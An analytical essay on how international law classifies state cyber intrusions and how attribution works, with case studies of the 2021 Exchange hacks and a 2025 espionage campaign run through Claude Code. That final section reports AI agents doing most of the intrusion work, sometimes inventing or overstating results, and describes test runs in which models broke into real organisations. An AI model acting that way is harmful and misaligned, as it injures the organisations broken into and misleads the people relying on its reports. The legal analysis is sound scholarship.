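# Automated intrusions at scale and the international law of espionage, sabotage and force

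## How international law sorts intrusions, and what automation adds

A cyber intrusion is entry into a computer system without the owner's permission. States break into one another's systems to steal secrets, sabotage equipment or pressure a government. Criminals do much the same, sometimes on a state's behalf. When an intrusion crosses a border, international law (the rules that bind states in their dealings with each other) determines whether a state acted unlawfully and what the victim may do in return.

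No treaty sets out when one state may hack another. Governments instead apply older rules from the Charter of the United Nations, which bans the use of force between states, and from customary law, which grows out of what states do in the belief that the law requires it. Hostile operations, mostly from Russian territory, hit Estonia in 2007, and government lawyers had no ready answer when asked whether Russia had used force, according to Schmitt and Pakkam's *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (2024). *Jus ad bellum* is the law on when states may resort to force. Groups of government experts, with all five permanent members of the Security Council taking part, agreed in 2013, 2015 and 2021 that existing law covers what states do online. Because these groups worked by consensus, they could explain little about the rules they named.

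The lawyers who applied older rules of international law to hacking mostly had in mind a team that picks a target, gets in, and decides at each stage what to do next. AI agents are AI models that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps by themselves. They make it possible to automate intrusions at scale, meaning that many intrusions run in parallel and people make few decisions about each one.

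### The Tallinn Manual

Legal advisers who want more than a list of rules often start with the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which has 154 rules with commentary. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research centre in Tallinn, Estonia, began the project in 2009 with the recent attacks on Estonia and the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia in mind. The first volume, published in 2013, covered force and war. For the 2017 edition, nineteen experts led by Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College added everyday incidents that fall well short of either.

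The *Tallinn Manual* is not binding. The CCDCOE's page on it says that it represents only the views of its authors, not those of NATO or any state. Schmitt himself, writing with Pakkam, insists that only states can make international law or interpret it with authority. The Manual matters because governments tend to draw on it when they write down their own views. It also records where the experts disagreed. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, gives an example in the *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy, West Point. The rule on what counts as an "attack" in wartime includes only what all the experts accepted: an operation that can be expected to cause injury, death, damage or destruction. Most of them also counted an operation that leaves a system needing new physical parts, and a minority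 counted one that merely makes a system stop working.

A third edition is in preparation. The CCDCOE launched *Tallinn Manual 3.0* in 2021 as a five-year project, invited comments from experts around the world, and said the new text would take account of states' actions and statements since the last edition but remain non-binding. Drafting was under way in 2025, when two scholars contributed material on the peaceful settlement of disputes, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025). The five years end in 2026, but the legal-affairs site Just Security still describes the project as ongoing in *Marko Milanovic*, its biography of one of the general editors. Liivoja's September 2026 survey of the field uses the 2017 text.

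### From espionage to armed attack

Lawyers sort intrusions mainly by their effect on the victim and give little weight to the technique. Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu compared the published views of NATO's members in a paper for the CCDCOE. *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, ComplexDiscovery's trade report on the paper, gives the thresholds on which most of those governments agree.

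| Category (rule in *Tallinn Manual 2.0*) | Threshold | Reply open to the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage (Rule 32) | Secret copying of information, with little or no other effect. No general ban in peacetime | Retorsion: unfriendly but lawful acts, such as sanctions or expelling diplomats |
| Breach of sovereignty (Rule 4) | Substantial harm on another state's territory, such as physical damage or injury. Negligible effects do not count; states judge the cases in between one by one | Retorsion, and countermeasures if the victim holds that sovereignty is a rule |
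| Prohibited intervention (Rule 66) | Coercion in matters a state is free to decide for itself, such as its elections | Retorsion and countermeasures |
| Use of force (Rules 68 and 69) | Effects comparable to those of a conventional use of force | Retorsion and countermeasures |
| Armed attack (Rule 71) | The gravest uses of force, judged by scale and effects | All of these, and self-defence, with armed force if necessary |

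A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a victim state may commit because the other state broke the law first. It must stop short of force and aim to make the wrongdoer stop, not to punish it. It need not be of the same kind as the original wrong, so a government may answer a hack by non-cyber means. Separately, a state in grave and imminent peril has a narrow plea of necessity.

Suppose that state A's intelligence service gets into the network of the company that runs state B's power grid. For six months it only copies engineers' emails, substation maps and passwords. This is espionage, which the Manual's experts placed in a chapter on operations that international law does not regulate as such, though the way a spy gets in can break some other rule. B can expel a few of A's diplomats in response. Then A's operators overwrite the software in four thousand control devices so thoroughly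 that B's engineers have to replace the hardware. Most governments would call this damage on B's territory a breach of sovereignty.

A month later, A threatens to cut power to B's capital unless parliament drops a bill on gas imports. This is an unlawful intervention because A is using coercion on a matter that is B's to decide. B passes the bill. A then overloads six transformers, which catch fire and injure a repair crew. This is a use of force because a small bomb would have done about the same harm. If A then brings down the whole grid in January, and people die in unheated homes and in hospitals without power, few governments would hesitate to call it an armed attack. B may then use military force in self-defense, as long as that force is necessary and proportionate.

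A needed only one break-in to do all of this. When B's engineers first find the intruder, they can see that someone has access but not why, since a spy and a saboteur would want the same foothold. The categories are also less of a scale of severity than they seem, because intervention depends on coercion and the others depend on harm. A's threat could have been an unlawful intervention even if A had never damaged a device.

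Governments also disagree about some of the steps. The United Kingdom treats sovereignty as a guiding principle, not a rule that a state can break, and the United States gives that view some support. On the British reading, ruining the four thousand devices is unlawful only if it amounts to something more serious than an intrusion on sovereignty. The United States does not distinguish force from armed attack, as Richard Visek, then the State Department's acting legal adviser, acknowledged in a lecture in April 2024. It could therefore claim self-defence when the transformers burn, while most of its allies would still be choosing among countermeasures. Many allies would count severe economic harm towards force as well as physical damage, which matters for malware that ruins companies without damaging equipment.

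### When a state has to answer

These categories matter only when there is a state to hold to them. The rules for this come from the Articles on state responsibility, completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it under international law and breaches one of its international obligations.

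Legal attribution is a judgement about whose act it was. Under Articles 4 and 8, a state answers for its own organs, such as its army or intelligence services, and for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is hard to decide how much control is enough, and harder when AI agents largely carried out the operation. Tracing an attack to a server does not attribute it in law, and neither does a minister publicly blaming a foreign government. Kasper and Veersalu found that NATO's members agree that no rule obliges a state to publish its evidence when it attributes an operation, although several think openness helps.

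The table describes breach. If a criminal gang with no state behind it had burned B's transformers for ransom, the harm would be identical, but no state would have used force. B might still have a complaint against the state where the gang sat. Most NATO members accept a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take feasible steps to stop others from using its territory to harm other states. Britain and the United States hold that this has not yet become binding law for cyber operations. Article 2 does not mention intention. That omission mattered little while states mostly did what their officials meant to do, but it matters more once software can take a step that nobody ordered.

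### Thirty-seven positions

States interpret these rules chiefly by publishing national positions, which are statements of how a government thinks international law applies to cyber operations. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, put the number of states that had done so at 37 in October 2026, fewer than one in five UN members. ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Law Toolkit 2025 update strengthens global legal framework for cybersecurity* gave 35 for a different database in 2025, so the pace looks slow, though the two counts may not use the same criteria. More governments have stated a position through the African Union or the European Union, each of which has a common position. By early 2026, seventeen NATO members had published their own positions and ten more relied on the EU's,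 while Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey had neither.

The count matters because of how customary law forms. A customary rule needs consistent practice by states and *opinio juris*, their belief that the law requires the practice. Most state practice in hacking is secret, since few governments admit to an operation and a victim may prefer to say nothing. Published positions are therefore often the only evidence of what a state believes the law to be. Schmitt and Pakkam count them as *opinio juris* outright. Liivoja also accepts that they count as *opinio juris* and help to interpret the treaties, but he considers their full legal significance unsettled.

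Customary rules bind even states that have never commented on them, which is awkward because so few have. Talita Dias, quoted in the University of Exeter's *New crucial guidance to empower nations to develop legal positions*, observed that the vast majority of legal positions came from the Global North. Since then, Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea released theirs in the run-up to the last session of a UN working group in July 2025, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* (2025). The CCDCOE, the University of Exeter and the foreign ministries of Estonia and Japan wrote a handbook for governments that want to draft a position. They consulted 46 nations on it, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *How NATO-accredited Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence Advances Legal Interoperability* (2025).

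Liis Vihul, who was managing editor of the 2017 Manual, told Plantera in *Where states draw the line in cyber law* that publishing a legal position can deter an adversary by showing where a state's red lines are, but that some states prefer ambiguity because it leaves them room to act. Kasper and Veersalu caution that a state's silence on a point should not be counted as agreement.

States have said very little about automation in particular. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* noted that diplomats had discussed autonomy for years in the forum on weapons but largely ignored it in the UN talks on cyber operations. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) forecast that states would remain reluctant to clarify how the law of war applies to cyber operations, just as discussion was turning to the speed and autonomy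 of AI.

### What changes when intrusions run by themselves

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. States have the same tools. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code product to break into technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies with little human supervision.

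International law usually assesses intrusions one at a time, which makes large numbers of them hard to judge. Ten thousand break-ins that each cause a victim to lose a day's work could count as ten thousand negligible events or one serious one, depending on whether lawyers may add them together. They have some means of doing so. Most NATO members consider an operation's scope and scale, as well as its severity, when deciding whether it violated sovereignty. The Commission's Articles recognise a composite act, a series of acts that together make up one breach, and some states argue that an "accumulation of events" can make small attacks amount to an armed attack. Victims and their lawyers have rarely used either idea, and neither has an agreed numerical threshold.

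Speed matters most in the response to an intrusion. In 2016 a program called Mayhem won a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which programs found and patched flaws in their own software while attacking their rivals, all without human help. A defender facing attacks at that pace will want defences that act just as fast. These raise few legal problems inside the defender's own network, but they become legally difficult when they reach back into a machine in another country, a practice known as automatic hack-back. A countermeasure is lawful only if a particular state has broken a particular rule, and a program that responds in seconds would have to conclude this from technical traces alone. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's paper, such systems would need to make complex legal and factual assessments, and a wrong one could escalate a conflict.

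Malware ran without live human control before AI agents existed. Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010 and wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, ran without live instructions because the plant's network had no outside connection. According to press and expert accounts, the United States and Israel built it. Its developers had put every function into the code beforehand, so people had made all the decisions in advance. The Australian paper generalises from cases like this. It treats autonomy as control that people exercise in advance, and autonomous software as a tool whose user remains answerable for it. That seems right for Stuxnet, but it fits an AI agent less well, since the operator supplies a goal and the agent works out which system to enter, and how, as it runs. A person still decides to launch the agent, but when one such decision sets off hundreds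 of intrusions, there may be nobody who chose a given victim or knew what kind of institution it was.

Effects also become harder to predict, for the same reason. The Australian paper said that the effects of offensive operations are generally known beforehand, so a state can design its tools to stay within the law, but it also warned that AI makes unintended effects more likely. Later evidence supports the warning more than the reassurance. In July 2026, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of its tests of hacking ability and found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations. That is about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a user who launches a handful of agents can probably ignore the risk, but a state that launches a hundred thousand should expect about four to break into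 networks it did not intend to enter, without knowing in advance which agents or whose networks. The rate comes from tests and could be much higher or lower in real operations, but as long as it is above zero, an accident that is very unlikely in one operation becomes foreseeable when a state runs enough of them.

### A difference of degree or of kind

The US Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy organised a workshop on 12 and 13 November 2025 on whether all this calls for different law. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, wrote it up in the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026). The participants agreed on most of the facts: AI makes intrusions harder to detect, could greatly increase their scale and success rate, and spreads quickly among states and private groups because cyber operations,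 unlike drones, need no hardware adapted to each physical environment.

They disagreed about the legal consequences. Some held that AI will not widen the range of effects a cyber operation can have, so the difference is one of degree and existing law is generally sufficient. Others replied that the technology changes too fast for anyone to be sure, and that the scale and frequency of AI-enabled operations may soon exceed states' ability to fix their vulnerabilities and keep their systems secure. They wanted scholars to revisit their legal conclusions as the capabilities develop. In her own summary, Klonowska writes that there are no qualitative differences that would challenge the application of existing legal regimes. However, the workshop dealt mainly with armed conflict, and most automated intrusions happen in peacetime, where the thresholds are vaguer and the permitted responses weaker.

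The "degree" view is hard to fault as a claim about classification. Every state that has considered when a cyber operation amounts to force judges it by its consequences, and the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever the weapon. Burning out a transformer would therefore be classified the same way whether an agent or a person did it. The British findings of November 2026 also support this view. The centre saw attacks that were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

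Liivoja's account of the dispute over data offers the other camp some support, though he was not writing about the workshop. The treaty that protects civilian "objects" in war dates from 1977. Data has since become enormously valuable, and nobody can say with confidence whether destroying it counts as attacking an object. The rule's wording has not changed and is still neutral about technology, but that did little to prevent this uncertainty. A large increase in the number of intrusions could create similar uncertainty in the rules that govern them, even without a new kind of harm, if it produced so many small harms that examining each case on its facts became impractical.

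The worry about capacity concerns whether a victim can still use the legal categories, while the argument it was meant to answer concerns whether those categories still fit. Before taking a countermeasure, a government has to establish who was responsible and what rule they broke, then choose a proportionate reply. Foreign ministries do this a few times a year, and each case takes months of work. If an adversary can run a thousand intrusions for the former price of one, many breaches may go unanswered even if all the rules remain in place. The problem arises first with espionage, because it is the cheapest to automate and because a single theft of secrets usually breaks no rule of international law.

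## The 2021 Microsoft Exchange hacks: when is mass espionage unlawful?

Exchange Server is a Microsoft program that organisations run on their own machines to handle email. In January and February 2021, hackers used four flaws in it, for which no fix yet existed, to read people's mail and install web shells, small scripts that let an outsider run commands on a machine. Microsoft released a fix on 2 March that closed the flaws but did not remove the web shells already installed, so intruders could still use them to get in.

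According to Nation Thailand's *U.S., allies accuse China of hacking Microsoft and condoning other cyberattacks*, analysts thought the thefts in January and most of February were stealthy and targeted. Then, in late February, shortly before Microsoft released a fix, hackers began leaving web shells on the servers of seemingly anyone who ran Exchange. People picking victims one at a time could hardly have kept up that pace, so software presumably found the servers and broke into them.

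Microsoft blamed a group it named Hafnium, which it described as state-sponsored and working from China. Once the flaws were public, others rushed to use them. *The 19th of July* (Soesanto 2021), a study of how governments responded, records that the security company ESET counted at least ten hacking groups.

Counts of the victims vary widely. The British government put the number of affected servers at more than 250,000, and the news report put it at about 140,000. The legal scholar Eichensehr (2021), in *United States Joins with Allies, Including NATO, to Attribute Malicious Cyber Activities*, cites estimates of 30,000 victims in the United States and hundreds of thousands worldwide. The White House figure of "tens of thousands of computers and networks" covers only those compromised by hackers linked to the Chinese state before the fix came out. The hacks did not affect customers of Microsoft's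 cloud email. Many of the victims were small businesses and local governments, but they also included the European Banking Authority, which took its email offline as a precaution.

By the end of March, owners had removed thousands of web shells, but hundreds remained on American machines. On 13 April the Justice Department announced that a court had allowed the FBI to remove the ones that one early hacking group had left. The FBI used each web shell to send the server a command to delete only the web shell, and then tried to notify the owners. It did not install Microsoft's fix or look for other malware the hackers might have added.

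### What governments said on 19 July 2021

The United States and its allies publicly blamed China on 19 July, four and a half months after Microsoft's disclosure. The White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) attributed the hack "with a high degree of confidence" to hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service. It described the hackers' activities as "cyber espionage operations" and said the hack had imposed "significant remediation costs" on mostly private victims. The State Department added that responsible states "do not indiscriminately compromise global network security".

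In the UK government's *UK and allies hold Chinese state responsible for a pervasive pattern*, the foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, called the hack "reckless" and demanded an end to "systematic cyber sabotage". British analysts were almost certain that a Chinese state-backed group had started it, but the harm they described was that it had very probably enabled large-scale espionage. Sabotage involves damaging things rather than just copying them, so Raab's word would put the operation in a more serious legal category than the facts his own government set out. In its *Statement on China's cyber campaigns* (2021), Global Affairs Canada described "unprecedented and indiscriminate exploitation" and said that several thousand Canadian organisations had been at risk, some even after installing the fix.

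The European Union did not blame the Chinese state. According to the Council of the EU's *China* (2021), the hackers had worked "from the territory of China", and their break-in had let in many other hackers who were still exploiting it in July. The EU denounced this as contrary to the "norms of responsible state behaviour" and urged China to take feasible steps against it. Soesanto explains the EU's caution by its lack of a procedure for attributing a hack collectively, its members' widely differing ability to trace one, and their reluctance to share secret intelligence with 26 other governments.

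NATO's members expressed solidarity with the victims and acknowledged that Canada, Britain and the United States had held China responsible. They called on all states, "including China", to uphold their "international commitments and obligations". Eichensehr counts this as NATO's first public attribution of hacking to China, but Soesanto denies that it was an attribution. Soesanto seems to be right, because the allies acknowledged the three members' conclusion without adopting it.

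None of these governments named a rule of international law that China had broken. The "norms" the EU cited are peacetime standards that UN members have endorsed. NATO's text describes them as voluntary, and ignoring one does not by itself entitle other states to take countermeasures. NATO's text also mentions "obligations", which could include legal ones, but the allies addressed them to every state and did not list any.

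In *To Condemn Chinese Hacks, Hate the Game Not Just the Players* (2021), Nick Beecroft, then at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, criticized the allies for never explaining why this hack deserved a rebuke that others had not received. He guessed that they were worried about how much modern economies depend on email, and about how indiscriminate the hack was. He wanted them to invoke a norm that China had accepted at the UN, on protecting the supply chain of digital products. The norm fits the case a little awkwardly, because nobody altered Exchange before it reached Microsoft's customers, whereas the year before, hackers had hidden malware in updates from the American software company SolarWinds. Still, his complaint applies to law as much as to norms, since other states have little to agree or disagree with when a government never states the rule.

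On 20 July China's foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, dismissed what he called "groundless accusations out of thin air", and China accused the United States of cyberattacks of its own. Norway had summoned the Chinese ambassador over the hacking of its parliament's email, and the Chinese embassy there said it was waiting for evidence. Zhao disputed the facts and his accusers' motives but, like them, made no legal argument.

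The allies' actions also don't show what they thought the law was. The United States announced criminal charges that day against four people accused of hacking for the Ministry of State Security, but the charges concerned break-ins between 2011 and 2018, not the Exchange operation. It imposed no sanctions over Exchange. Public criticism and summoning an ambassador are only retorsion, which a state may use even if the other side has not broken international law.

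### The law on spying from a distance

Under Rule 32 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, as summarised in Cyber Law Toolkit's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, cyber espionage by a state in peacetime "does not per se violate international law", but the method may. (The toolkit is a public database that the CCDCOE runs with the University of Exeter and the Czech cyber agency.) If a spy flies to another country and plugs a memory stick into a ministry's server, the spy's government has put an agent on foreign territory without consent, which the International Court of Justice treats as a breach of sovereignty. If the spy wrecks the server while getting at the files, the government is also responsible for the damage, but copying the files does not add to either breach.

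Most of the Manual's experts thought that an unlawful operation stays unlawful even if its purpose is to collect intelligence, the Cyber Law Toolkit notes. A minority held that espionage creates an exception for certain operations that would otherwise be unlawful.

The Exchange hackers did not need to enter their victims' countries, so whether they broke the law depends on how the law treats remote intrusions. In *Eye on the Spy* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2021), the law lecturer Russell Buchan summarises the majority view among experts that a remote operation breaches another state's sovereignty only if it causes harm there, which must at least impair the working of a computer system. On this view, copying mail from a server is lawful because the server still delivers mail.

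Governments disagree about whether an intrusion must cause harm to violate sovereignty. *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Opinio Juris, 2024) lists the United States, Germany and New Zealand among the states that require some harm. France, Iran and Switzerland consider unauthorised entry into a system on their territory enough. For years they were the only three states to say so, but on 2 February 2024 the African Union, which has 55 members, took the same side in its common position. Terry (2024) argues in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* that the harm requirement was never convincing and is now very hard to defend.

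Britain, by contrast, does not accept that sovereignty is a rule, and it entered a reservation when NATO's members reaffirmed in 2020 that it is. A British lawyer arguing that the Exchange hack was unlawful would therefore have to show prohibited intervention or a use of force. The hackers made no demands and caused no physical damage, so Raab had no obvious legal rule to support the words "reckless" and "sabotage".

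France could easily have made the legal complaint, because under its own reading of international law each break-in at a French company was a breach from the moment of entry. But on 19 July its official accounts only retweeted the EU's declaration without comment, according to Soesanto's database of government posts. Two days later, the French cyber agency warned of a large and continuing intrusion campaign by a group that the EU had just linked to China's territory.

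Buchan defends the French reading. He argues that a government may decide who crosses its physical border, and that there is no principled reason to give less protection to its decision about who enters the networks on its soil. One objection is that nearly every government spies, so nearly all of them would break a rule against unauthorised entry. Some scholars conclude that custom has made an exception for espionage. Buchan replies that only public practice can make custom, that states rarely admit to spying, and that very few have defended it as lawful. After Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance in 2013, Mexico condemned it as contrary to international law.

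His reply counts against the exception, but it also weakens the rule he prefers. If secret practice does not count, we must rely on the public record, and much of that record consists of protests like those of July 2021. Governments were protesting a very large hack, yet they did not mention sovereignty. Their silence is weak evidence, since it may have been political, but it gives no support to the claim that states regard remote entry as unlawful in itself.

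The broad reading also limits how victim states can respond. Every server from which the FBI deleted a web shell was in the United States. If hackers had been using a server in Ghana to attack American companies, the FBI could technically have sent it the same command. But under the African Union's position, a state has no power to enforce its law on foreign territory in response to hacking that comes from there. Most governments that require harm for a violation could probably defend such a deletion, because it would leave the server in better order.

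### Three arguments about scale

If copying the mail on one server is lawful, it is not obvious why copying the mail on a hundred thousand should be unlawful. Lawyers have pointed to the cost of cleaning up as a possible reason. Michael Schmitt, who led the drafting of the Manual, made this argument about SolarWinds, where the hackers had also left back doors. He suggested that the hack arguably did enough damage to breach sovereignty because operators had to make repairs to restore the integrity of their systems.

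Buchan objects that this would cover nearly every hack, because almost all intruders exploit some weakness and almost all victims have to do something about it afterwards. He also rejects the compromise of counting only significant repairs, because nobody could say in advance which repairs are significant.

The first half of his objection is weaker for Exchange than it looks. Everyone who ran Exchange had to install Microsoft's fix, whether or not anyone had broken in, so the flaw caused that work, not the hackers. But the hackers did cause the work of finding and removing web shells, because they had altered the machines. This separates Exchange from an operation in which a spy logs in with a stolen password, copies some mail and leaves. The argument still has to show that a server with a web shell on it has lost some function. In the ordinary sense it has not, since mail still arrives.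 If part of a mail server's function is to keep strangers out, then any successful break-in impairs it, and the harm requirement has no effect. It seems more honest to count a lasting alteration as harm in its own right, though this modestly extends the experts' view and no government adopted it on 19 July.

In their official statements, governments criticised the Exchange hack as careless, calling it "reckless" and "indiscriminate". Microsoft's Tom Burt also spoke of "indiscriminate attacks" in TechTarget's *US government formally names China in Exchange Server hack*. Kellen Dwyer, a former US Justice Department official, compared the hack with the SolarWinds operation, which he told the *Wall Street Journal* was "relatively cautious about imposing collateral damage", according to Mind Matters' *U.S. and Allies Formally Accuse China of Exchange Server Hack* (2021). SolarWinds affected about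 two hundred organisations, while the Exchange hackers targeted some 30,000. Leaving a back door on every server in reach exposes each owner to any criminal who finds it, as well as to the spy.

The complaint that the hacks were reckless is morally strong but hard to turn into a legal one. A state's reckless behaviour is unlawful only if it breaches an obligation, and no settled rule obliges a peacetime spy to limit the damage to bystanders. An army at war, by contrast, has to take precautions to spare civilians.

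The facts are also less clear than the word suggests. According to the Justice Department, other groups followed in early March, after the flaws and the fix became public, and used the flaws to install their own web shells, so they did not need the first group's. Each web shell that the FBI deleted had a unique name and location, which made it hard for owners to find, and presumably for strangers too. The department said only that someone could have used these web shells to get further in. An independent criminal's separate break-in is not China's act. The argument is then left with only the exposure itself, since a machine was less safe for weeks because a state had altered it. The repair argument already counts that harm.

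The opposite view is that volume makes no legal difference. If reading one foreign mailbox breaks no rule, neither does reading a million. Buchan, who thinks remote spying is unlawful at any scale, also considers the Exchange hacks similar in scale to other states' operations in recent years.

Copying data does no harm that would count toward a harm requirement, however many servers are copied. But small harms to many servers can add up to substantial harm, because the sovereignty at stake belongs to the state, not to each server's owner. A government assessing whether an operation did substantial harm on its territory therefore has to count the harm across the whole territory. Most NATO members accept this in principle when they say that scope and scale matter. The EU came close to applying this reasoning on 19 July 2021, when it complained of "systemic effects" on its economy and society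 as well as losses to particular victims, though it drew no legal conclusion.

### Adding up small repairs

Whether the harm is substantial can depend on whether it is counted per server or in total. In an invented example, each victim spends one hour installing Microsoft's fix and five hours looking for web shells and changing passwords, and a technician costs $80 an hour. The hour for the fix doesn't count, because the owner would have needed it anyway. That leaves $400 per server, which no government would call substantial harm. For the 30,000 servers in the American estimate, the total is $12 million, or 150,000 hours, about a year's work for 83 people.

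| Reading of the law | One server, $400 | 30,000 servers, $12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty is not a separate rule (Britain) | No breach | No breach, unless the hack amounts to intervention or force |
| Harm is required, and a system must work less well | No breach | No breach, because the mail kept flowing |
| Harm is required, and cleaning up counts | Too small | Arguably a breach |
| Unauthorised entry is enough (France, African Union) | Breach | 30,000 breaches |

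The number of intrusions decides the legal outcome only in the third row. In the second, intrusions into 30,000 servers that all still work do not add up to a violation. In the fourth, a single intrusion is enough, although the number would still affect how serious the violation was and how strong a response would be proportionate.

Even in the third row, the lawyer has to show that the break-ins belong together. This is fairly easy for those before 2 March, because they used the same flaws and the same kind of back door and, if the American account is right, the hackers worked for one ministry. After that date, at least ten groups were at work. The rule on composite acts could join several waves into one breach if a single state was behind them, but it could not include break-ins by independent criminals. A cautious lawyer would therefore start from the White House's count, which covers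 only break-ins before the fix, rather than the British total of a quarter of a million.

The costs also have to be added up separately for each state. A survey that Soesanto cites found 167,055 vulnerable Exchange servers worldwide on 7 March 2021, only 194 of them in Japan. If hackers had broken into all 194, the cost to Japan at the same prices would be $77,600. The same operation might then breach American sovereignty but not Japan's. Japan joined the allies on 19 July without mentioning Exchange, and Soesanto thinks the small number of servers is the most likely reason.

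No government has said how much harm makes espionage unlawful. If the limit were $10 million, the hackers would cross it in the United States at the 25,000th server, and that break-in would look just like the first. A team working by hand might notice that it was nearing the limit, but a program that scans the whole internet would keep going unless someone had built in a stopping point, and it may not record which country each server is in. The state that launched it might learn only afterwards, from its victims, that its espionage had become unlawful somewhere.

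### Practice since 2021

Governments have become more willing to name a culprit. In May 2025 the Czech government blamed a hack of its foreign ministry on APT31, a group associated with China's Ministry of State Security. NATO's members recognised that finding in the *Statement of solidarity by the North Atlantic Council* (2025) and said that the campaign had hit an unclassified network, "causing damage and disruption". The EU repeated the Czech finding, named the Ministry of State Security, and recalled that it had urged China to act in 2021. Iceland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs also published the EU's statement, as *Cyber* (2025). By then EU members had a shared legal text, which they had lacked in July 2021. ComplexDiscovery reports that in November 2024 they adopted a common understanding of how international law applies in cyberspace.

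"Damage and disruption" is a more useful phrase for a lawyer than "reckless". It describes the effects most allies look for when deciding whether an operation breached sovereignty, and it could support a legal claim about what was otherwise ordinary spying on a foreign ministry.

On 24 November 2026 reporters disclosed that hackers had got into an unclassified system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) use to analyse public and commercial information. Officials in Washington stressed how little harm had been done. A source quoted in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) said that "no other systems are currently at risk". Another source, cited in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026), said that the disruption was over and had not touched classified systems. The ODNI said that neither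 critical capabilities nor classified systems had been disrupted, according to a Reuters report relayed in *CIA Cybersecurity Breach* (Santos, 2026).

The officials' account would make a legal complaint harder, although they were not giving a legal opinion and governments have good reasons to play down a breach of this kind. The United States is among the states that require harm, so it would have to show that the intruders, rather than the clean-up, disrupted the system, and that the disruption was more than negligible. Nobody has said publicly whether the intruders copied, changed or deleted anything, and nobody had publicly identified them by 25 November. If they were criminals working for themselves, they broke American law, but no state breached American sovereignty by breaking in.

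## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude: proving who is responsible

In November 2025 Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, of hacking into other organisations using Claude Code, a product that lets its Claude models write and run software. The governments that blamed China for the Exchange hacks in 2021 had intelligence services to rely on, but Anthropic is a private company and based its accusation on what it had seen on its own platform. According to its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it noticed the hacking in mid-September, spent ten days tracing the accounts, banned them as it found them and warned the organisations affected. Beijing denied any involvement, The Express Tribune reported.

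Anthropic's records make it unusually easy to show what people told the AI agents to do. But legal attribution depends on whom those people worked for, and Anthropic has published very little evidence about that.

### How much the operators supervised

The operators entered a target, and a framework they had built split the job into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network, testing a password or copying a database. It gave these tasks to several copies of Claude, which worked on different targets at the same time. Most of the tools were free ones that security testers use every day. Anthropic counted roughly 30 targets in several countries and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

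The company estimated that the agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved both the move from scouting to breaking in and the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network. They also made the final decision on what data to take and keep.

Anthropic gave timings for two examples. In a break-in, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network from inside. The operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. In a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. By the time the operator reviewed the theft, Claude had already created a hidden account for getting back in and downloaded the results, so the operator only had to decide which data to take away.

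At the pace of the first example, one person could have approved break-ins at all 30 targets in one to five hours. The operator's share of the time in these examples is about 3 to 5 per cent, well below the 10 to 20 per cent that Anthropic estimated for the whole campaign, presumably because people also spent time setting it up.

Two minutes is too short to check a summary, and these needed checking because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. For this reason, some outside researchers cited by Just Security doubted that the campaign had been very effective.

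The fabricated results also matter as evidence, because the agents kept the campaign's records. Their files listed the services they had found, the passwords they had taken and the steps they had completed. Some of the recorded successes may never have happened, so a government that wanted to use such files to prove a theft would have to compare them with the victim's own systems.

### Three kinds of attribution

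Lawyers and investigators use "attribution" to mean different things. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by two Chinese and two European lawyers, distinguishes three kinds. Technical attribution establishes facts about an operation, such as where it came from and what methods and machines the attackers used. Political attribution is a public declaration that somebody was responsible. Legal attribution is the only kind that can justify a countermeasure.

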